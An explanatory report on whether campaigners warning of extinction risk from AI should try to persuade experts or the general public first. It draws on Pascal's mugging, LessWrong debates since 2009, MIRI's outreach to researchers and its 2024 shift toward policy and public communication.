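# Whom to persuade about unusual technological risks: experts or the general public

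## The question, the audiences and the terms

Some scientists, philosophers and campaigners believe that a new technology could cause an unprecedented catastrophe, at worst human extinction. They have limited time, money and credibility, so they must choose whom to convince first: specialists, the general public, or the officials and company staff who make the decisions. Physicists faced this choice over nuclear weapons, and biologists over genetic engineering. People worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about it openly since at least 2009, and their dispute is this report's main case.

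### What makes a risk claim unusual

An unusual risk claim is a claim that a technology could cause a very large harm that has never happened. The likelihood of that harm cannot be determined from past frequencies, which ordinary safety work depends on. Airlines and hospitals have good checklists because people recorded many engine failures and patient deaths.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) explained that trial and error does not work for the largest hazards, because the first error leaves no one to learn from it. He called these hazards existential risks, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom added that people may find these risks hard to take seriously because they have never seen one come true. At the time of the first atomic test, some people worried that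 the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, since the people who had to decide could act only on what they knew. A warning can therefore be reasonable when it is given and still turn out to be false.

There is also no decisive test to run before the harm occurs. In the case of AI, researchers and executives often state a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will end in extinction, collapse or permanent human disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that these figures have no standard method behind them and that each reflects an individual's assumptions about timing, technical difficulty and governance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examined where such assumptions differ, using language models to break down the arguments of guests on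 the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, into separate premises. On existential risk it found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides differed over forecasts and causation, but rarely over present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result fits the definition, because the disagreement concerns the questions on which today's evidence is weakest.

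Another difficulty is that these claims sound like science fiction or religion. A machine that turns on its makers is the plot of the *Terminator* films, and the coming end of the world is a theme of apocalyptic religion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". The resemblance has no bearing on whether a claim is true, but it gives a busy listener a quick reason to stop listening. That reason is not foolish, since most past prophecies of doom have failed.

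### Expected harm and Pascal's mugging

The usual argument for listening anyway starts from expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8 million expected deaths. By this reasoning, a risk can deserve a great deal of attention even if the harm will probably never happen.

Price's rule for the burden of proof is that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the probability at which people should start to take a risk seriously. Price uses commercial aviation as a rough guide. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. A technology that threatens the whole species should be at least that safe. Anyone who wants to dismiss the worry therefore has to be extremely confident, while the person raising it needs to show only that the chance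 is not negligible.

The obvious objection is that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's wager that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But a very short description can specify a number far too long to write down, so the stranger can increase the number of threatened deaths much faster than the threat becomes less plausible. Multiplying the number of deaths by the probability that the threat is real then makes paying seem rational.

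In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) works through a version with figures. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour (2021) extends the story by having the mugger draw on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

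Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes a cautious limit of one in a million, above which the charge of mugging should not apply. People routinely guard against risks this small and consider it prudent. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots rehearse an engine failure in the simulator and plan for one before each take-off. Astronomers search for planet-killing asteroids although the chance of a collision is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. The 1 in 1,000 risk in the sum above is 1,000 times Lewis's limit, so by this standard the charge does not apply to it.

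A commenter on Lewis's post objected instead to probabilities that have no solid basis. The asteroid estimate is based on long observation of the sky, so it might deserve trust even if it were one in a trillion, whereas an invented number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This objection is more awkward for people who warn about AI, because their estimates lack that kind of support whatever their size. Lewis replied that a sceptic should lower such an estimate, heavily if necessary, and then take the reduced figure at face value.

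The phrase "low-probability, high-impact" is disputed. LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe at under 1 per cent in a 2023 post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), so the phrase fits his view. It does not fit the view of Yampolskiy, who regards permanent control of a superintelligent machine as effectively impossible. According to Lewis, most people who work on existential risks think those risks are much more likely than an airliner crash. Yudkowsky, who named the mugging and became one of the best-known people warning about AI, objected early on to how critics used the idea. He argued that a large payoff does not show that the probability is small, according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*.

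A high probability of disaster does not answer the objection either, at least for an individual. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) asks the reader to imagine that God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and that a stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in return for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but the wallet's owner should look at the chance that handing it over changes the outcome, which is close to nil. One reply to the post said that arguments about AI are more often about what a government or society should do, and a whole society might well be able to change the outcome. Another said that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. The force of the objection therefore depends partly on the audience, since a minister can do more about the risk than a shop assistant can, and a million shop assistants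 together might do much more than one.

### What each audience can do

Experts, meaning recognised researchers in a field relevant to the claim, can check the argument for mistakes or turn a vague worry into a research field with methods, students and results. They usually cannot stop a product or pass a law.

The general public means people with no professional role in the technology or its regulation. Few of them can test a technical argument, but they can vote, protest, give money and choose what to buy. Politicians and companies have reason to notice when enough of them act.

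Officials and insiders are the legislators, civil servants, advisers and company staff who can act on a warning themselves by funding research, writing rules or delaying a release. Their difficulty is deciding when to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

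These groups overlap, since a senior researcher at an AI company is both an expert and an insider, but their powers are distinct. In Price's account of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, engineers recognized the danger but couldn't persuade the people with the authority to stop the launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo to their managers six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Their managers at first recommended a delay but gave way when NASA officials challenged them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100.

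### Who counts as an expert

Price advises decision-makers who face a novel risk to listen to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are". Price acknowledges that the experts were easy to identify in the case of *Challenger*, because the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. The qualification matters a good deal for AI, where it is much less clear who the experts are.

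The people who build AI systems are the natural candidates for experts, but building a technology and forecasting its effects on the world are different skills. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares AI researchers, who know the subject but have no particular training in prediction, with "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records on questions about world events but tend not to know the subject. There is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. Artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work, is a one-time event, so forecasters cannot build a track record on it. Skill on short, precise questions, such as what score a system will reach on a given test next year, may not carry over to long and vague ones. The paper also cites a 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong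 and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

A third group specializes in AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of these specialists in a Delphi study, a method that collects expert judgments over successive rounds of questions. It used specialists because telling 24 kinds of risk apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. According to the paper, however, specialists may be less accurate with probabilities, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. It also cites earlier research which found that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters do.

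The answer therefore depends partly on which experts are chosen. Anyone who proposes to persuade "the experts" has to say which ones, and an opponent can nearly always name others. In May 2023, a group of prominent researchers and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk. Political leaders treated it as the view of the field, although the field was deeply divided, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out.

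### The question as LessWrong users put it in 2009

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit organisation, co-founded by Yudkowsky, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, abbreviated as SIAI or SI.

In May 2009 a supporter of similar ideas put up a website of essays on AI safety, timed to coincide with a new film in the *Terminator* series, whose hostile computer is called Skynet. *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, a post by the user Roko (2009) on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that Yudkowsky had helped to start, asked whether such a site would do any good. Roko had explained the problem to many clever people, and almost all of them had found some reason to do nothing. He suspected that most people follow the opinions around them rather than analyse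 an issue for themselves. For example, they unplugged their phone chargers, which use trivial amounts of power, because doing so had become accepted. Roko therefore asked how to change the opinion of millions of people on AI efficiently.

The user mattnewport doubted that persuading the public would help, even if it worked. If wide concern for the environment had led mostly to gestures, as in the phone charger example, why would wide concern about AI lead to anything better? Apart from giving money to the Singularity Institute, mattnewport could not see what an average person was supposed to do, and thought useless or harmful responses fairly likely. Two anecdotes from another user, jimmy, are consistent with this doubt. A roommate agreed that AI risk was a big deal but, as far as jimmy could tell, was not going to do anything differently. A friend was terrified, but decided it was better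 to forget the whole thing because there was so little chance of making a difference. Roko replied that public concern about the climate had produced more than gestures, citing the Stern review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. In Roko's view, public opinion came first, then serious research and policy, and then solutions.

Richard_Kennaway made the opposite proposal, arguing that only people working on AI, "thousands at the most", needed to take the problem seriously, and that surely they had all heard of it by now. But Roko reported that almost nobody in Roko's own AI research department knew of the issue. AlanCrowe went through the contents page of a leading journal on machine intelligence and found handwriting analysis, face recognition and camera geometry, but nothing that resembled a machine improving itself out of control. Researchers doing such work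 had little reason to think the warning was about them, which was a problem for both Kennaway's plan and Roko's. Roko also argued that the public has to understand the issue because research on safe AI needs money, politicians influence who gets it, and voters choose the politicians.

Users in the thread also disagreed about expected harm. Vladimir_Nesov held that, given the stakes, even a modest probability of disaster was reason enough to act. An anonymous user replied that refusing to build AI without proof of safety also put survival at stake, because it might leave humanity less able to cope with other threats. The user derekz, a donor to the Singularity Institute, thought that its supporters had not yet earned a hearing from anyone. In derekz's view, they had shown that a catastrophe was possible and then called it likely without laying out the steps, which was why outsiders compared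 them to a religious cult. Under *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, derekz argued that more publicity would not fix that. Decades of films had already made everybody aware that AI might kill them, just as everybody knew about meteors and engineered viruses, and derekz wanted to know which of these dangers got the attention of policymakers and their advisers, and why.

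## The case for persuading experts first

The case for persuading experts first can start from derekz's 2009 complaint that the Singularity Institute's supporters had not earned a hearing. There are four independent arguments for it: experts can find mistakes, other audiences ask experts whom to believe, few people build the technology, and a speaker without standing can put listeners off the subject.

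### Finding the mistakes

A reader of *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post critical of MIRI, gave two reasons for remaining unconvinced about AI. First, MIRI was worried about machines that did not exist, and the reader knew of no reliable way to predict which technologies people will develop. Second, MIRI seemed to have too little contact with computer science departments. People who study epidemics must survive rigorous criticism to pass peer review and win government grants. The reader thought MIRI's trouble with public relations came partly from not having faced such criticism.

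In a comment on *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, a 2012 LessWrong proposal, one user gave an example of a mistake that only specialists notice. Yudkowsky had defended the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, partly because it has a very short description. The commenter objected that a theory must also predict what one particular observer sees, and that Yudkowsky's argument had left out the extra description needed to pick that observer out of all the branches. Another user answered that rival interpretations need the same extra description. The commenter's broader point was that half-understood mathematics impresses people who know less than the author, but a competent researcher who spots the gap will also distrust what the author writes about AI.

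A commenter on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 LessWrong post, argued that an outsider with an extraordinary idea should ask experts to review it before creating a movement, asking for money and telling everyone that the world is going to end. If the experts were not persuaded, the commenter said, the idea might still be right, but the outsider should become less confident and look for more evidence. The commenter had assumed that no expert was interested in MIRI's concerns, and withdrew the remark when someone pointed out that a standard AI textbook co-written by Peter Norvig discussed them.

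Such a review can show that a step in the reasoning fails, but it cannot confirm the conclusion of an unusual risk claim.

### Telling others whom to believe

Most officials and journalists cannot check an argument about advanced AI, so they look at who believes it. In 2009 the academic publisher Springer brought out *Apocalypse When?*, in which Willard Wells calculated how long humanity is likely to survive. Larry Carter, an emeritus professor of computer science, at first wondered whether Wells was a crackpot, but gave the ideas a chance because Wells had a doctorate from Caltech and a scientific career. A critic on LessWrong thought Wells had hardly studied the subject, and added that most people could not tell such a book from an argument that had survived 15 years of debate.

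In *Contrarian Excuses*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that unorthodox views are less accurate than standard ones on average, so a neutral outsider should give them a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. He advises anyone who wants more than that to point to outward signs that tend to accompany unorthodox views that prove right. Support from recognised experts is an obvious candidate, and the charity evaluator GiveWell later asked MIRI for endorsements.

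In 2009 Hanson asked Yudkowsky how he could be so confident that no world-class AI expert knew something relevant that he did not. A panel of AI researchers, including the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, had reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied that he had no such confidence. He assumed only that specialists in particular AI techniques had made a snap judgment, because nearly everyone new to the subject did, and he said he had talked nonsense himself in his first years. He added that the researchers were not rejecting his arguments, because they did not know he existed. He would take notice as soon as someone broke the problem into parts and argued about each, as he thought the philosopher David Chalmers had begun to do.

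Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had done little to change that, since he had not submitted a compact version of his main arguments to a standard journal or asked the panel's members for their reasons. Hanson thought it looked like a contest over status, in which Yudkowsky expected the researchers to come to him. Yudkowsky answered that he had not tried to win senior researchers' attention because it would take a huge effort and probably still fail.

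Another participant pointed out that Hanson himself disagreed with most biologists about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Most of those biologists had never given it much thought, and AI researchers might be in the same position. Hanson accepted that unorthodox thinkers are sometimes right. But most people cannot work through the details of such a dispute, so he asked how they could tell which unorthodox thinkers to believe.

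Both explanations for the researchers' silence were reasons to write a paper for them. If they had good objections, the paper might have brought those out, and if they had never encountered the argument, it would have introduced them to it. Yudkowsky's only remaining argument against writing one was that it would take too much effort.

Some people also judge speakers by the audience they choose. One LessWrong commenter argued that an expert who addresses the general public at the expense of peers deserves less trust. The commenter held up as a model Edward Witten, one of the most prominent living physicists, who mostly does research and does not write popular books. Another user in the thread had never heard of Witten, which the commenter took as proof of the point. This rule is rough and does not count against someone who convinces colleagues before turning to the public.

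### Reaching the people who build it

Kennaway's view that only the people working on AI needed persuading came up again in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. A newcomer to LessWrong asked why anyone outside a small clique of computer and cognitive scientists should think about the problem. Another user answered that funding agencies, legislators, investors, military decision-makers and bright students choosing a career could all matter a great deal.

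*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* put numbers on the idea. It assumed that one researcher, picked at random, will have the decisive insight, and that humanity will survive only if that person takes safety seriously. Let A be the probability that someone creates such an AI, R the share of researchers whom 100 good papers in the right journals would convince, and C the cost of one paper. Each dollar then reduces the risk of extinction by

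A × R / (100 × C)

The post set A at 10 per cent, R at 30 per cent and C at $100,000, the cost of a graduate student for a year. The result is 3 in a billion per dollar. With 7 billion people alive, that comes to 21 expected lives per dollar, although the post gave the figure as a little over two, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Even two lives per dollar made the author suspicious of the model. But the estimate would have to shrink at least another thousandfold to cancel the benefit, and the author could not find a reason to reduce it that much.

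Yudkowsky thought the central assumption was wrong, because a researcher who cares about safety does not necessarily know how to build a safe machine, and may have to abandon a promising design for a much harder problem. If that researcher retires instead, the next one in line carries on. He compared this to dealing through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. Someone would eventually build an unsafe machine unless the people working on a safe one finished first, and persuading academics would delay that only briefly.

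Others replied that some convinced academics would start working on safety, not just hesitate. Universities had far more clever people than MIRI ever would, and already had a way to pay them. Critics also argued that commercial or military competition might favour reckless projects, in which case the winner would not be random. The figures in the model are guesses, so the dispute depends on what safety requires. Persuading the builders could be enough if safety mainly requires care, but if it requires discoveries that nobody has made, persuasion helps mostly by recruiting people to make them.

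### The damage a speaker can do

*Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post by a mathematics graduate student writing as multifoliaterose, argued that a speaker with low credibility could be worse than no speaker. The post took it as common ground that more people should think seriously about existential risk, but argued that talking about the subject achieves this only if listeners find the speaker credible. If they don't, they make a half-conscious mental note against the speaker's claims, whether or not the speaker is right. If they also know that the speaker campaigns against existential risk, they make a similar note against the cause. The reaction is stronger when they suspect the speaker of seeking attention or status. Other people then avoid the subject too, so that they won't be associated with someone who has odd beliefs.

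The author applied the argument to Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague would have the task of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one appeared. Listeners could easily take this as a claim that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's, which they could not check. Most of the smart people the author had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and the author believed this had made them less inclined to think about existential risk.

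The post concluded that giving money to the Singularity Institute probably increased existential risk, and advised donors to withhold their money until the institute required its staff to be careful about claims that people would not believe. Carl Shulman, another LessWrong user, thought that the institute had done some harm of this kind but had still helped the cause overall. According to the author, Vassar believed that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. The author was unconvinced, but acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding of Vassar. A commenter objected that people with a great deal of money are often not very rational, and their money would still help.

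The evidence for net harm came only from one person's acquaintances, and other people reported different reactions. One reader had become interested in AI risk because Yudkowsky's essays were so clear. Another admired his direct answers to awkward questions and thought that hedging for the sake of appearances would lose him more respect. But a newcomer who already took technological risks seriously reported that things on LessWrong kept setting off "red flags". The author replied that the claim was about the average effect, which nobody had measured.

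A more basic disagreement was over whether a hostile listener is worse than an ignorant one. The newcomer who had asked about the clique of scientists thought a hostile listener was no worse, at least for fundraising, because a few enthusiasts can outweigh any number of people who think you are mad. That may be true of donors, but it is less plausible in a small research field, where the people who laugh at an idea may also review the papers and hire staff.

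In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (October 2010), the author conceded that this post and its sequels had themselves failed in a sense, and urged people in an argument to frame their ideas with the other side's perspective in mind. In a February 2014 note, the author wrote that the original picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative. The note described the concerns as legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and said they no longer applied to MIRI, which had changed a great deal.

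### MIRI's approach to researchers, 2011 to 2015

Journal papers were the obvious way to reach specialists. Some papers on AI risk had appeared by 2011, but the leading machine learning and computer science journals were harder to get into because their editors did not consider philosophy or predictions about the future part of their subject.

The 2012 proposal therefore included direct conversations with researchers as well as introductory papers. It named three people whose work seemed excellent and relevant: the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The institute was also studying scientists who had given up dangerous work or become campaigners, to learn why they had done so. Early examples included Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project before the end of the war, and Paul Berg, who joined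 the voluntary pause in recombinant DNA research that preceded the Asilomar meeting. One commenter warned that approaching the most important researchers could do the most damage if the institute still looked like a group of cranks. Another suggested starting with the few who already sympathised, since they could advise on how to persuade the rest.

In October 2013, three outsiders met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, to question the plan. They were Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In MIRI's transcript (2014), Karnofsky asked whether the strategy was aimed at "the right group of people". Muehlhauser replied that technical research attracted more brilliant people than strategic writing and was better received in universities. Steinhardt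 doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI itself.

Karnofsky also thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a hand-picked team, and needed to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky had reservations about this plan because he couldn't picture how everyone would learn to build a safe AI without someone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Muehlhauser shared the concern, because people could use published work on safe AI to build a dangerous system.

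They also disagreed about how to present a problem to academics. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description was enough, while Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before handing it over. MIRI had been promoting the "Löbian obstacle", a puzzle in mathematical logic about how a system can trust the reasoning of a successor as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and did not consider it a big obstacle to building AI. Steinhardt, one of the academics the problem was meant to attract, had heard him explain this several times but had still thought that MIRI regarded it as a real barrier.

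Steinhardt discussed the subject again with Muehlhauser in January 2014 (summarised in MIRI 2014). He thought differences in culture and language separated MIRI from other researchers more than gaps in the argument did. He would have begun the argument with the bad results of poorly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous systems, then asked how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had already drafted a paper along those lines, but some people were not excited about the framing.

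Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI in 2015, expected his biggest change to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He acknowledged that the old institute had made obvious mistakes, and said he had many opportunities that Muehlhauser had not had a year earlier. MIRI had gained better access to researchers, but it had not won over the field. One member of a student group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, later recalled that most of the group had worried about AI well before machine learning experts did. Prominent researchers did sign the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, but AI had advanced enormously by then, and it is hard to say how much MIRI's earlier outreach contributed.

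### Three objections

Academic careers give people little reason to work on speculative questions, however important. A LessWrong user complained that universities reward findings for being true but not for being important, so scientists publish more papers on dung beetle reproduction than on human extinction. An academic who studied the long-term future of AI reported being turned down for promotion to full professor and being thankful for tenure. Karnofsky replied at the 2013 meeting that researchers could join the field for its good problems rather than its importance, and that people would say more intelligent things about the subject once it had some standing. Universities already study nuclear war and asteroid impacts, so the size of a catastrophe does not by itself keep a subject out. But Karnofsky's reply answers the objection only if someone first supplies the problems and the money,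 as MIRI found.

Specialists also have a stake in their technology. After the 2009 panel, one commenter suggested that AI researchers might expect to lose funding if they endorsed the public's fears, and that this could affect which arguments seemed reasonable to them. Hanson listed the complaint that standard experts are biased as one of the excuses unorthodox thinkers make. People who raise money by warning of disaster also have an interest, so bias alone does not settle whom to believe. Scientists sometimes act against their own projects, as Rotblat and Berg did, and a warning from such a scientist is especially persuasive because giving it requires a personal sacrifice. But the institute had sought out scientists who changed course, so its examples cannot show how often the rest carry on.

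Finally, the process may be too slow. The same user who complained about dung beetles expected that building a community of thousands of researchers would be either expensive and quite slow or free and "glacially slow". Yudkowsky's image of the deck of cards raises the same concern, since the next builder may not wait for researchers to agree. Supporters of the academic route replied that a small team had little chance of solving the problem alone, and that a young field is easier to influence than an established one. Nearly 13 years passed between *Existential Risk and Public Relations* and the 2023 statement. That delay would matter little if dangerous AI were a century away, but someone who expected it within 20 years had good reason to approach other audiences at the same time.

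## The case for going straight to the public

In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how soon artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. That left little time to win over a reluctant academic field. MIRI had spoken mostly to technical people until then, but a few months later it published a strategy update that put policy and communications ahead of research.

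### Why MIRI changed course

The institute had changed direction before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making such a machine pursue the goals its makers intend. It began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", and by 2024 the institute thought it very unlikely that anyone else would solve alignment in time.

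Meanwhile, in March 2023, a *TIME* article by Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. People with no technical background often reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. MIRI's leaders still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but they considered every other plan they knew of even less promising.

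In a dissent added to the update, staff member Lisa Thiergart wanted technical research addressed to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, and expected more from a research consensus than from new laws over the next one to three years. A commenter instead challenged the premise, arguing that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Even if the commenter was right, a halt might still be worth campaigning for because it would give researchers more time.

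### Popular demand, consent and time

Companies and governments would lose a great deal by slowing AI down, and people who favour a public campaign don't expect them to do it unless voters or customers insist. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, interviewed in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), argued that the cause will never match the industry's money and political influence without allies who have power of their own. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted over 530 meetings on AI policy between the industry and ministers, beginning in late 2024.

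Gains won in private can also disappear quickly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credited insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Felix De Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, drew a related lesson from climate campaigning, that advocates should never let an industry "set the narrative". De Simone thinks some safety advocates still divide AI companies into good and bad when all of them are in the same race.

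That worry has some basis in history. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of the danger and also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, compared this to people worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. But *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, so the example also supports the case for keeping quiet in public.

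Another argument is that people are entitled to know about a product that might kill them if they never agreed to the risk, however hard they are to persuade. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025) complained that companies were developing superintelligence without broad public consent. The signatories of the statement it announced want a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the technology is safe. The entitlement to know is a reason not to keep the public out of the discussion until the experts have finished, though it does not settle who should hear first.

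Experts may not settle the question in time. MIRI does not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, and does not think it needs to. Ordinary people have no career in AI to protect. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), Thane Ruthenis suggests that most of them assume programmers write and understand all the code inside an AI system, and that they respond appropriately when told otherwise. But their agreement may be shallow. The roommate whom jimmy persuaded in 2009 agreed and then did nothing, and MIRI regards technical people as its most deeply convinced supporters and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win over.

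### Refusing to soften the message

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published a strategy for convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. As a smaller first step, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical arrangements they would need if they later decided to stop.

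MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Since some of them could not check MIRI's claims, MIRI also had to reach the people they turned to for advice, especially those with experience in national security. It was going to the public partly to reach officials, since elected politicians want to please their constituents. It also planned to keep talking to technical people, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard. Supporters of the academic route make much the same point.

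Several people advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility, but she declined for three reasons. Plenty of organisations were already offering a diluted version of the message, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. And Duleba thought only the full message would lead politicians to take such drastic measures. The last reason is the most persuasive, since an official who has heard only about modest dangers has no reason to support anything beyond modest rules. MIRI accepted that some people would dismiss it or stop inviting it for a while.

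Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) pointed out that the moderates and MIRI both say they are simply stating their honest opinion, and that each also believes its own opinion makes the better publicity. This coincidence is a reason to be wary of both sides' claims about what works.

The failure of California's SB 1047 could be evidence for or against speaking bluntly about extinction. The bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalled advising its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped to write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because people who really expected everyone to die would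 hardly ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

MIRI's own staff also disagreed about audiences. Veterans knew the many ways clever people misread the argument, the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to ordinary readers, and each group doubted the other's approach. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Duleba had concluded by the spring that these differences were a major obstacle to publishing anything, and some of the team were disappointed with how little they published that year.

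### The book and its endorsers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. Its title summarizes its claim that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. People who don't know Yudkowsky and Soares may suspect from such a title that they are cranks, and praise from well-known people helps remove that suspicion.

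Soares described how he and his co-author sought praise for their book. Unsolicited emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey mostly got no answer. The pair approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. People they had a slight personal connection to also responded well, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the geneticist George Church. Most people who work in AI declined to comment. So did most elected officials, though some praised the book in private.

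Many of the most surprising endorsers were distinguished in fields other than AI. Their support could show a newcomer that serious people took the subject seriously, but it couldn't replace technical checking by an AI researcher. The list also included some computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio and Bart Selman, who had already said publicly that they were worried.

The full texts in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) also show that not all the endorsers accept the claim in the book's title, so counting names would overestimate support for it. Jon Wolfsthal, a former nuclear adviser to President Obama, found the case for near-certain annihilation compelling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was heading towards extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Suzanne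 Spaulding, a former senior official for homeland security, told readers that they need not agree with the book's predictions.

### What MIRI reports about the results

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views, but the campaign cost far more than the book earned. In December 2025 MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It also said it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence or to know how much of this interest would turn into action.

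MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) also lists television appearances, a newspaper article calling for a halt and a talk by Soares at Harvard that spread widely on TikTok. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at that talk, in which the 89 matched participants' median estimate of the risk was 70 per cent afterwards. People who choose to attend a talk about a book on this subject are hardly typical of the public.

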